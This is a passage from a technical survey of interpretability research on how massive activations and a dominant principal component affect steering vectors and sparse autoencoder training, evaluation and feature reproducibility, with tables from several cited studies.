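Perplexity also depends on the part of the vector perpendicular to the concept direction. With the norm and concept score held fixed, rotating this part by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) raised perplexity by 5% to 6%, and rotating it by 0.2 radians raised it by 22% to 23%. A steering vector with unintended perpendicular components could raise perplexity similarly, even if it produced the right concept score.

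### Why a longer vector might help

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for information other than the steered concept. This can't be true for the next block, because normalization gives it the same input whatever the vector's norm. The norm can matter only after that block adds its output to the stream. Adding the same output changes the direction of a longer vector less, so what was already in the stream, including the steered concept, keeps more of its influence. This may help if strong steering makes the later blocks produce poor outputs.

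A longer vector doesn't always lower perplexity. At high strength, matched addition had much lower perplexity than spherical steering, which differs from it only in norm. Plain and rescaled addition also differ only in norm, but their perplexities were close at every strength.

Plain and rescaled addition barely turn spike tokens, while matched addition and spherical steering impose the target score on every token they steer. At $\gamma=0.7$, this would turn a perpendicular spike token by 44 degrees. If steering included the first token of the test passages, damage to the sink could have raised perplexity. Additive spherical steering, which also turns long vectors as far as short ones, did have much higher perplexity than rescaled addition. But matched addition and spherical steering turn a spike token equally far, so a damaged sink alone can't explain the perplexity gap between them. Repeating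 the comparison without steering the first token would help show whether sink damage raised perplexity.

### Which tokens have unusual norms

Aparin and Gaintseva found that the first prompt token in the Llama and Qwen models can have a disproportionately large norm and behaves like an attention sink. After the first few positions, norms vary much less. Among generated tokens in the instruction-tuned versions, the standard deviation of the norm is 11% to 16% of the mean, so adding a fixed vector to these tokens has a fairly even effect.

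In Gemma-2-9B-it, by contrast, norms vary a great deal across most layers, even at the last prompt token, where the variation is from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to the model's "post-norm architecture", presumably meaning its extra normalization of each block's output, but they did not test the explanation. The massive activations that Owen and colleagues linked to the BOS token can't directly explain variation at the last token. For Gemma, scaling the steering vector to each token's norm is therefore safer than giving it a fixed length.

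### How much steering different positions tolerate

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, measured the limit on steering strength at different token positions. They define this limit as the smallest multiple of the steering vector at which most outputs start to become incoherent. They used difference-in-means vectors for 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, and generated up to 32 tokens per answer.

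| Steered tokens | Limit in Gemma-2B-IT | Limit in LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

Gao and colleagues used these rough limits to set the range of their experiments, but imprecision probably doesn't account for a tenfold difference. The number of steered tokens can't fully explain it, because each model tolerated the same strength at one prompt token as at all output tokens. Steering the whole prompt seems to do more harm. A likely reason, described in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), is that steering a token changes its key, which affects how much attention it receives, and its value, which affects what it contributes. Every output token can attend to the prompt, so steering all of the prompt alters the context for the entire answer.

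Attention sinks could also be involved, since steering all prompt tokens includes the first one. Damage to the sink is more likely to come from changes to ordinary tokens, whose queries may no longer align with the sink's key, because steering turns these tokens much further than the spike token. If the vector had a length of 10, adding five times the vector would turn the spike token in the worked example by about 1 degree and a perpendicular ordinary token by 69 degrees.

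No study seems to have isolated sinks as the cause. A direct test would be to steer every prompt token except the spike tokens and check whether the limit rises above 5. Measuring the sink rate during steering would also show whether the sinks weaken before the text becomes incoherent.

The effect of steering depends on token position even among ordinary tokens. In a few examples with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Klerings and colleagues tried to make the model repeat "It is snowing" in the past tense. Steering only the last verb token in the prompt had no effect, but steering all the verb tokens worked, as did steering only the generated token before the verb. When they steered throughout generation, the model began "It was a day", which has the right tense but no longer mentions snow.

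## Sparse autoencoders: distorted reconstruction scores and feature rankings

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns by minimizing squared error, so a direction that holds nearly all the variance dominates both its training and its reconstruction score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an SAE can seem to explain 99.96% of the variance while missing a third of the variance outside that direction. They also found that a second training run often doesn't find the features that seem to matter most to a model.

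### Ten models, several seeds

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. They took activations from a middle layer over five million tokens of Wikipedia text, cut into passages of at most 128 tokens. Using such short passages makes first tokens a larger share of the data, which makes the first principal component (PC1) more dominant.

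Each SAE had four times as many features as the residual stream has coordinates, or 3,072 for GPT-2. All were TopK SAEs, which keep the 64 largest positive feature activations at each token and set the rest to zero. This fixes the sparsity directly, so the training loss contains only the squared error. Every feature's decoder direction had length one. For most models, Delisle and Tan trained five SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data.

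### The dominance factor

The usual score for an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. For activations $x$ with mean $\bar x$ and reconstructions $\hat x$,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}.$$

The error has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of these parts add up to the whole. If PC1 holds a share $w$ of the variance, the score therefore splits into

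$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where content FVU is the same fraction computed without PC1. In these SAEs, PC1 contributed less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term hardly matters:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}.$$

Delisle and Tan call $1/(1-w)$ the dominance factor. If PC1 accounts for 99% of the variance, the factor is 100. An SAE with a total FVU of 0.2% then leaves 20% of the content variance unexplained.

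| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
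| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The SAE for Qwen2.5-7B has the lowest total FVU in the table but the highest content FVU. The SAE for Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU but the third-highest total FVU. Researchers who compare models by total FVU are mostly comparing the share of variance in PC1.

The Qwen SAE can still be useful with a content FVU of 33%, since reconstructing each token from its 64 largest principal components outside PC1 leaves 47% of the content variance unexplained. "Content" also seems a fair name for what remains after removing PC1, because removing it in eight models changed the average accuracy of linear probes on four text classification tasks by at most 0.2 percentage points.

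The dominance factor depends on the text as well as the model. In the earlier worked example, one direction held 99.5% of the variance in a text of 128 tokens and 85% in a text of 4,096 tokens. A content FVU of 20% would give a total FVU of 0.1% on the short text and 3% on the long one.

Total FVU is also a poor guide to how much a reconstruction degrades the model's predictions. When Delisle and Tan replaced the activations with the SAE's output, the prediction loss rose by 0.115 nats in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.080 in Gemma-2-9B, although Gemma's total FVU is 180 times higher. Content FVU doesn't predict the rise in loss across models either. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU but the second-largest rise, at 0.176 nats. Content FVU is probably most useful for comparing SAEs trained on the same model.

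Removing PC1 from the score doesn't remove all the influence of massive activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 1.9% of tokens with the largest norms still account for about a quarter of the squared error outside PC1. A small relative error at such a token can be large in absolute terms.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) had already reported this mismatch in GPT-2. First tokens had especially low normalized reconstruction error. Yet in the layers where these tokens have very large norms, replacing the original activations with their reconstructions hurt predictions more at the first position than elsewhere.

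### Features that depend on the seed

SAEs that differ only in their random seed often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched features between such SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M. Many of the unshared features still had good explanations, so Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

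Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that important features recur across training runs more often, on average, than unimportant ones. This is expected, because the data should determine important features more tightly. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and compared stable features, which recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, with unstable features, which recurred in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also covered much the same subspace in every run, although their individual directions differed.

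### The top of the ranking

Delisle and Tan found the opposite among the most important features. To measure a feature's importance, they set it to zero in the reconstruction and recorded how much the model's loss rose. They checked how many of the top 50 features had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that of at least one feature from another run. The last column instead measures importance by multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient of the loss.

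| Model | All features shared | Top 50 by zeroing | Top 50 by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0% | 47.5% | 53.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0% | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56% | 38% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 45.5% |
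| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 16.0% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The two Gemma models do not show this pattern, and Delisle and Tan connect this with PC1's smaller share of the variance in those models. But when importance is ranked using gradients, the top features in both Gemma models are shared less often than their features overall. The Llama models are in between. Their PC1-related features are active almost only at the BOS token and account for less of the total importance.

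The problem affects only the top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's top 300 features, 60.1% are shared, which is more than in the SAE as a whole. Across all features, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive rank correlation in every model (0.11 to 0.19), which agrees with the average result of Gerasimov and colleagues. But removing many unstable features did not badly damage their reconstructions, as it should have if those features rebuilt most of the variance, so PC1 probably played a smaller part in their SAEs.

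Researchers often choose features to study from the top of a ranking, so errors there do the most harm. The top features are also harder to explain. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe GPT-2's top 100 features and another predict from the descriptions where each feature would be active. The average AUC was 0.47, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen features. When the two language models swapped roles, the gap was smaller, with averages of 0.67 for the top features and 0.71 for the random ones.

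### How tiles rebuild one direction

PC1 itself is the same in every run, but an SAE can rebuild it in many ways. Suppose an activation is $a v$, where $v$ is the PC1 direction, and take any direction $u$ of length one at right angles to $v$. Two features can rebuild the activation exactly if they point along

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

and each has an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$. Their parts along $v$ add up to $a$, and their parts along $u$ cancel.

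Since $u$ could be any direction perpendicular to $v$, there are infinitely many exact solutions, and TopK's squared error is the same for all of them. If another run uses a direction perpendicular to both $v$ and $u$, its features have a cosine of $\cos^2\theta$ with those of the first run. At 60 degrees this is 0.25, far below the threshold of 0.7.

Delisle and Tan call such partly aligned features tiles. They measure a feature's alignment as the squared cosine between its decoder direction and PC1, and found three groups:

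- Features with an alignment below about 0.01 recurred at the normal rate for the SAE.
- Tiles, with intermediate alignment, recurred at most 2.6% of the time. Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its active features.
- Features with an alignment of at least 0.6, which Delisle and Tan call canonical, recurred in every run. Four of the ten SAEs had one, Gemma-2-2B had two, and the other five had none.

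Tiles made up between 2 and 66 times as much of the total importance as their number would suggest. The algebra shows why removing one can do so much damage. If $d_-$ is missing, the reconstruction becomes

$$\frac a2\, v + \frac a2\tan\theta\; u.$$

For the spike token in the worked example, with a length of 2,968 and tiles at 60 degrees, this leaves a component of 1,484 along $v$ and adds 2,570 along $u$, where the component was previously zero.

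Real SAEs split the reconstruction across many more features. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features at a token with massive activations have an alignment with PC1 of at least 0.01. Suppose 63 features, each with an alignment of 0.05, contribute equally along PC1. Removing one takes away only 47 of the 2,968 along PC1, but leaves about 205 in an unrelated direction, more than ten times the length of an ordinary token's vector.

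Normalization makes the stray component more harmful than the missing length. If a spike token loses some of its length along PC1, the next block receives nearly the same input, because RMSNorm rescales the vector. A stray component changes the vector's direction, by about 4 degrees in this example. Blocks near the end of the model also cancel the massive activation, but they were not trained to cancel the stray component, so it could remain when the model makes its prediction.

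### Where the damage comes from

To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed each top-50 feature's whole contribution, only the part along PC1, or only the part perpendicular to PC1. They did this for one feature at a time, and the table shows the sum of the 50 resulting increases in loss, in nats.

| Model | Whole feature | PC1 part only | Perpendicular part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.83 | 0.06 | 4.71 |
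| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.68 | 0.56 | 2.35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.99 | 0.69 | 1.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Losing part of PC1 clearly isn't the main cause of the damage, but the test doesn't prove that broken cancellation is, because a tile with an alignment of 0.05 lies almost entirely outside PC1. A direct measurement of cancellation supports that explanation. Delisle and Tan added up the squared lengths of the perpendicular parts of PC1-aligned features and divided by the squared length of the sum of those parts. Without cancellation, the ratio would be about 1, as it was for random sets of features. For the PC1-aligned features, it was 457 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B.

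In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the PC1 parts of all 50 features at once raised the loss by 4.43 nats, whereas the increases from removing them one at a time added up to only 0.28 nats. The model therefore depends heavily on PC1 but very little on any single feature's share of it.

The ranking also depends on what replaces a removed feature. Delisle and Tan replaced each active value with the same feature's active value from a different token. Overlap among the top 50 features rose from 5.5% to 83.0% in GPT-2, and it rose to 96.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Massive activations are nearly constant, so a feature that is active mainly at first tokens probably receives a similar value, which preserves the cancellation. The problem remained in Pythia-1.4B, where overlap was 27.5%. Replacing a feature with its mean didn't help, because the mean includes all the tokens where the feature is zero.

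In GPT-2, most of the problem comes from the first token of each passage. When Delisle and Tan left out predictions made there, the proportion of the top 50 features that were shared rose from 5.5% to 70.0% without any retraining. The original ranking therefore mostly reflected how well GPT-2 could predict the second token.

### A penalty on magnitude

If TopK produces tiles because its training loss is the same for all exact solutions, adding a small penalty that favors some of them should make the solution more reproducible. Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, $\beta\sum_j z_j$, to the loss. Rebuilding $av$ exactly requires a sum of at least $|a|$, and the sum equals $|a|$ only when every active feature points along the activation. Two tiles, each at angle $\theta$ to the activation, require a sum of $|a|/\cos\theta$, which is twice the minimum when $\theta$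 is 60 degrees.

They trained five SAEs on GPT-2 at each strength. In the table, "partly aligned" means an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3.

| $\beta$ | Top 50 shared | All features shared | Active features per token | Content FVU | Partly aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.00 | 13.94% | 65 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 63.97 | 13.89% | 97 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.80 | 13.87% | 461 |
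| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.47 | 13.87% | 1,307 |

The overlap among the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. This is strong evidence that the instability comes from the training objective and is not inherent to reconstructing these activations.

With the penalty, the number of features partly aligned with PC1 grew twentyfold, although the algebra suggests that a single feature along PC1 should have replaced the tiles. These partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred in other runs, compared with 3% before. Their directions outside PC1 also became much more similar between runs. The simple example has only one direction to rebuild, while real activations also contain content, and the penalty seems to produce a reproducible way of combining that direction with the content.

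Results were similar in Pythia-1.4B with two seeds. Sharing rose from 10% to 94% at $\beta = 0.1$, and content FVU fell slightly. At $\beta = 10$, sharing was 98%, but only about 8 features were active per token and content FVU had more than doubled, to 53.5%. High reproducibility alone does not show that an SAE is good.

### Five training objectives

SAE designs differ in whether they penalize the size of activations, so Delisle and Tan compared five of them:

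- **TopK** keeps the 64 largest activations at each token.
- **BatchTopK** keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number can vary between tokens.
- **JumpReLU** sets activations below a threshold to zero. In this version, the training procedure recalculates the thresholds from the data.
- **Gated** SAEs decide separately whether a feature is active and how large it is. The penalty applies to the decision, not to the size.
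- **ReLU with an L1 penalty** directly penalizes the sum of the activations.

The table gives the percentage of top-50 features shared between runs. These rankings include only the 1,500 features with the largest mean squared activations and are based on less text, so some TopK figures differ from those above.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
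| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

ReLU with an L1 penalty is the only SAE design with high feature sharing across seeds in every model. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds.

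Gated SAEs give erratic results that also depend on the settings. In Pythia-6.9B, raising the penalty's strength from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%. A test on GPT-2 suggests that this happens because gated SAEs don't penalize feature size. Applying a size penalty only to the parameters that set a feature's size raised sharing from 11% to 89%, while applying it only through the shared encoder left sharing at 10%.

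L1 penalties also shrink all activations towards zero. Gao and colleagues (2024) adopted TopK partly to avoid this, and partly because TopK reconstructs activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity. In the GPT-2 experiment, TopK with a small magnitude penalty kept its reconstruction quality, which suggests a compromise. Even if a penalty makes every run reach the same solution, the model may use a different one.

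### Dense latents and opposed pairs

Earlier research studied the same directions through dense latents, which are features active on more than 10% of tokens. Many researchers suspected that these were training errors. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, June 2025) argues that most of them reflect something real in the residual stream.

Their main evidence is a retraining experiment on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The cause must therefore be in the activations, although the experiment doesn't show that each dense latent matches a separate feature of the model.

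Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. Sun and colleagues (June 2025) explained fewer than half of the dense latents. The roles they found include tracking a token's position in a sentence and regulating how confident the model's predictions are.

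In each SAE they examined, one pair of features reconstructed most of PC1, with a cosine above 0.75. The pair's meaning was not obvious, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove the pair or produce many more like it. A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an alignment of 0.56, close to the 0.6 that Delisle and Tan require for a canonical feature. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had two canonical features, which may be such a pair. The June 2025 study thus concentrated on a model where a few stable features represent PC1, rather than one where dozens of tiles dominate the ranking.

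Tiles are not always dense. The number active at ordinary tokens implies that an average tile is active at roughly 4% of those tokens in GPT-2 and about 25% in Qwen2.5-7B. A search for dense latents would therefore find many of Qwen's tiles but could miss most of GPT-2's.

Gao and colleagues (2024) found a related feature in their GPT-2 SAEs, which normalize each token's vector first. The third-densest latent was always active at the first position, usually with a value between 14.6 and 14.8, which is consistent with the near-constant values of massive activations. It was also weakly active on about 30% of tokens, with no apparent meaning.

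On both readings, PC1 is a real and important part of the residual stream, which is why SAEs learn features for it, but the individual features may be arbitrary. Sun and colleagues (June 2025) acknowledge that dense latents could span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions. Tiles are an extreme case of this, so a tile can be an artifact of one training run even though it helps rebuild a real direction.

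Researchers disagree more about the opposed latents. The first-position latent in GPT-2 always had an opposite. Gao and colleagues (2024) attributed this to "optimization failure", in which the extra latent cancels unwanted activity in the main one. This explanation seems plausible for massive activations. Spike tokens lie far to one side of the mean and ordinary tokens lie close to it, so a single latent could represent most of the variation. Two latents make more sense when both ends of a direction carry information, as with some pairs in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the active latent switches when the topic changes.

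## Sparse autoencoders: normalization, filtering and removing the dominant direction

The most effective remedy so far is to remove PC1 from the activations before training an SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan call this a bypass. With it, the most important features in the affected models recur in most training runs, and the SAE reconstructs the remaining variance better. Most public SAEs use simpler preprocessing, which usually brings the reconstruction score close to content FVU, but some versions fail badly at spike tokens.

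### One constant for the whole dataset

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For each SAE, they multiplied all activations by a single number,

$$S = \frac{\sqrt d}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert},$$

which makes the average length $\sqrt d$, or 64 for this model's residual stream. Layers with very different norms can then share the same training settings. This matters most for SAEs with an L1 penalty, because doubling the activations quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty.

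After scaling by a constant, a spike token 155 times as long as an ordinary token is still 155 times as long, and PC1 still accounts for the same share of the variance. Outliers can also distort the constant. In the earlier example of 127 ordinary tokens and one spike token, the spike raises the average norm to 42, so ordinary tokens would end up with a length of 29 instead of 64. He and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the BOS and end-of-text tokens out of training.

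### Normalizing each token

For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Gao and colleagues (2024) rescaled every token separately. They subtracted the mean $m$ of the token's coordinates and divided by the length of the result:

$$\tilde x = \frac{x - m\mathbf{1}}{\lVert x - m\mathbf{1}\rVert}.$$

Every token then has length one, so one spike token among 128 accounts for 0.8% of the total squared length instead of 99.5%. For one of these SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was 1.03 times total FVU in the normalized space, compared with 10.9 times in the original space.

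The problem returns when researchers convert the reconstruction back to the original scale, because this multiplies each token's error by the token's original length. A 1% error at the example's spike token becomes an error of 30, which is more than the length of an ordinary token. In Qwen2.5-7B, SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on normalized tokens left 47.4% of the content variance unexplained in the original space, compared with 32.3% for standard SAEs. The model's prediction loss was also 0.15 nats higher. In GPT-2, the differences were small.

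Normalization also discards the length of each token's activation vector, so researchers have to store it separately to rebuild the activation. As with probes, normalization doesn't help with an outlier dimension that dominates most tokens.

### Leaving out the first token

If massive activations occur only at the first token, excluding that token should be enough. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance with and without the first token, using texts of up to 128 tokens.

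| Model | All positions | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS token | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without BOS token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Excluding first tokens works in GPT-2 because they make up nearly all its spike tokens. About 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens had very large norms, which is close to the proportion of first tokens in these short texts. In Pythia-1.4B the figure was 2.9%, so many of its spike tokens must occur after the first position. The result also depends on tokenization, since Llama-3.1-8B apparently has spike tokens after the first position too when there is no BOS token.

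Filtering by position can also miss tokens it is meant to remove. In Gemma-2-2B, dropping the first position lowered PC1's share of the variance only from 76.5% to 66.7%, while dropping all special tokens lowered it to 14.9%. Padding had probably moved the BOS token out of the first position in many sequences.

Where the exclusion works, it also makes important features more reproducible. In GPT-2 SAEs trained without first positions, 40.4% of the top 50 features recurred in other runs, up from 5.5%. The 40.4% rate is about the same as the rate for all features in those SAEs.

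### Filtering by norm

Filtering activations by norm can catch spike tokens at any position. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes SAEs for seven Qwen models. When training the SAEs, the team dropped activations with extremely large norms, which were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

The team gives no cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on six of the SAEs for Qwen3-8B. In layers 7 and 18, every cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations, which is expected if the filter caught the first token of each 128-token text. The ratio of content FVU to total FVU, which had been between 92 and 220, fell to about 1.03. In layer 30, however, the highest cutoff removed nothing and the ratio stayed at 4.0, while the two lower cutoffs reduced it to 1.09. Researchers therefore need to check a cutoff at each layer.

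An SAE trained without spike tokens can be very bad at reconstructing them. Over all tokens, the layer 7 SAEs had a total FVU above 100%, which is worse than replacing every activation with the mean. Delisle and Tan found the same problem in GPT-2 SAEs trained on filtered data. These SAEs were slightly better than standard ones on ordinary tokens. But when their reconstructions replaced the activations at every token, the prediction loss was 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. Anyone running a filtered SAE inside a model should therefore keep the original activations at the tokens that the filter would remove.

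As with standardization for probes, filtering should come before calculating the mean. In the 128-token example, the spike token shifts the mean by about 23 along its own direction, which is more than the length of an ordinary token's activation vector. If researchers remove the spike token but still subtract the old mean, every ordinary token has a large offset along that direction.

### How the released SAEs compare

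Delisle and Tan tested 50 SAEs from five public collections on Wikipedia text. The table gives the median ratio of content FVU to total FVU. A ratio near 1 means total FVU is a fair guide to content error.

| Collection | Treatment of outliers | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | Normalizes each token | 1.03 |
| Llama Scope | Leaves out start and end tokens | 1.02 |
| Gemma Scope | Leaves out start, end and padding tokens | 1.05 |
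| Gemma Scope 2 | Leaves out start, end and padding tokens | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | None in this test | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope, without extreme norms | Filters by norm | 1.03 |

Some layers differ from the medians. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, the ratio for Gemma Scope is 1.56, so PC1 must still account for at least 36% of the variance. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs are for Gemma 3 1B, where PC1 accounts for at least half of the variance in two of the three layers tested. Leaving out special tokens is therefore not always enough to make PC1's share of the variance small.

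For a public Pythia-160M SAE, total FVU rose from 2.4% on 128-token texts to 11.9% on 2,049-token texts, while content FVU fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

### Whitening

Whitening, also used for probes, gives all directions the same variance, so PC1 no longer stands out. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whiten the activations before passing them to the SAE, adding a small constant to each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix to avoid dividing by zero. They then undo the whitening on the SAE's output and calculate the squared error in the original space.

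One study compared SAEs trained with and without whitening on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. It used a probe that can read only one feature to test how well individual features match recognizable concepts. For TopK SAEs, whitening raised the probe's accuracy from 0.754 to 0.809 but lowered explained variance from 0.837 to 0.794. On two tests of how cleanly features separate concepts, whitening made no significant difference for TopK SAEs but greatly improved the scores of ReLU SAEs.

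It is unclear why whitening produces this gain. Whitening is linear, so an encoder and decoder could learn it in their own weights. It must therefore help by changing how training proceeds or how features compete. PC1 still dominates the training loss because the error is measured in the original space. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening makes reconstruction worse because it gives noisy directions the same importance as informative ones.

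Delisle and Tan also tested whitening, but added a much larger constant to each eigenvalue, equal to 0.01% of PC1's variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, this is about 300 times the average variance of the other directions. Their version therefore mainly shrinks PC1 and leaves most other directions in nearly their original proportions. It lowered content FVU from 32.3% to 19.6%, close to the 20.2% from removing PC1, but total error was 2.4 times as high as without whitening.

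### Cosine scoring

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, change how the SAE chooses its features. A standard encoder scores feature $i$ by the inner product of the activation and a learned vector $w_i$, so a token that is 155 times as long gets scores 155 times as high. They replace this score with

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c\rVert^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i},$$

where $x_c$ is the activation minus the decoder bias. The exponent $a$ controls how much length matters. At $a=1$ the score is an inner product with a unit-length $w_i$, up to a constant factor, and at $a=0$ it depends only on direction.

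The SAE learned the exponent $a$ during training. In layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, $a$ settled at about 0.26, so a token whose activation vector was 155 times as long would get scores only 3.7 times as high. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of single-feature probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.770 | 0.667 |
| Cosine, one shared exponent | 0.769 | 0.808 |
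| Cosine, one exponent per feature | 0.771 | 0.813 |

The probe results are averages over eight tasks and three training runs. The largest gains are in identifying languages and programming code, but the average improvement is still 9.1 percentage points without those tasks. The standard SAE is more accurate only on sentiment, by 3.5 points. Naihin and Stambler suggest that length carries useful information about sentiment.

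Most of the improvement came from features that the standard SAE had not learned. When Naihin and Stambler restricted both SAEs to the 8,661 features they had in common, the gap shrank to 2.0 points. The standard SAE's other features had 86% of their activity on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. Reweighting the training loss to offset the effect of norm closed at most 7% of the gap, so the problem seems to lie in the scoring itself. However, all three SAEs scored about 20% when a language model judged whether individual features were interpretable.

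Naihin and Stambler also report that the standard SAE collapses on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. Its reconstructions there were 9.5 times as long as the originals, and its explained variance was −184, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for the cosine SAEs. An independently trained SAE scored −136.

These figures are hard to reconcile with an overall explained variance of 0.770. If reconstructions were consistently 9.5 times as long as the originals on a quarter of all tokens, the error from those tokens alone would be at least 18 times the total variance. Naihin and Stambler note that they divide by the variance within each quarter, but this doesn't seem to explain so large a gap. The two scores may cover different tokens, or a few extreme cases may inflate the average length ratio. The probe results are stronger evidence for the method.

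Cosine scoring also has limits. An early version, which ignored length completely, explained under 1% of the variance because scores between −1 and 1 were too small to reconstruct vectors with norms around 400. The gain was only 3.4 points in Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm. The method leaves the squared error unchanged, so a dominant PC1 can still make total FVU misleadingly low.

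### Removing PC1 and adding it back

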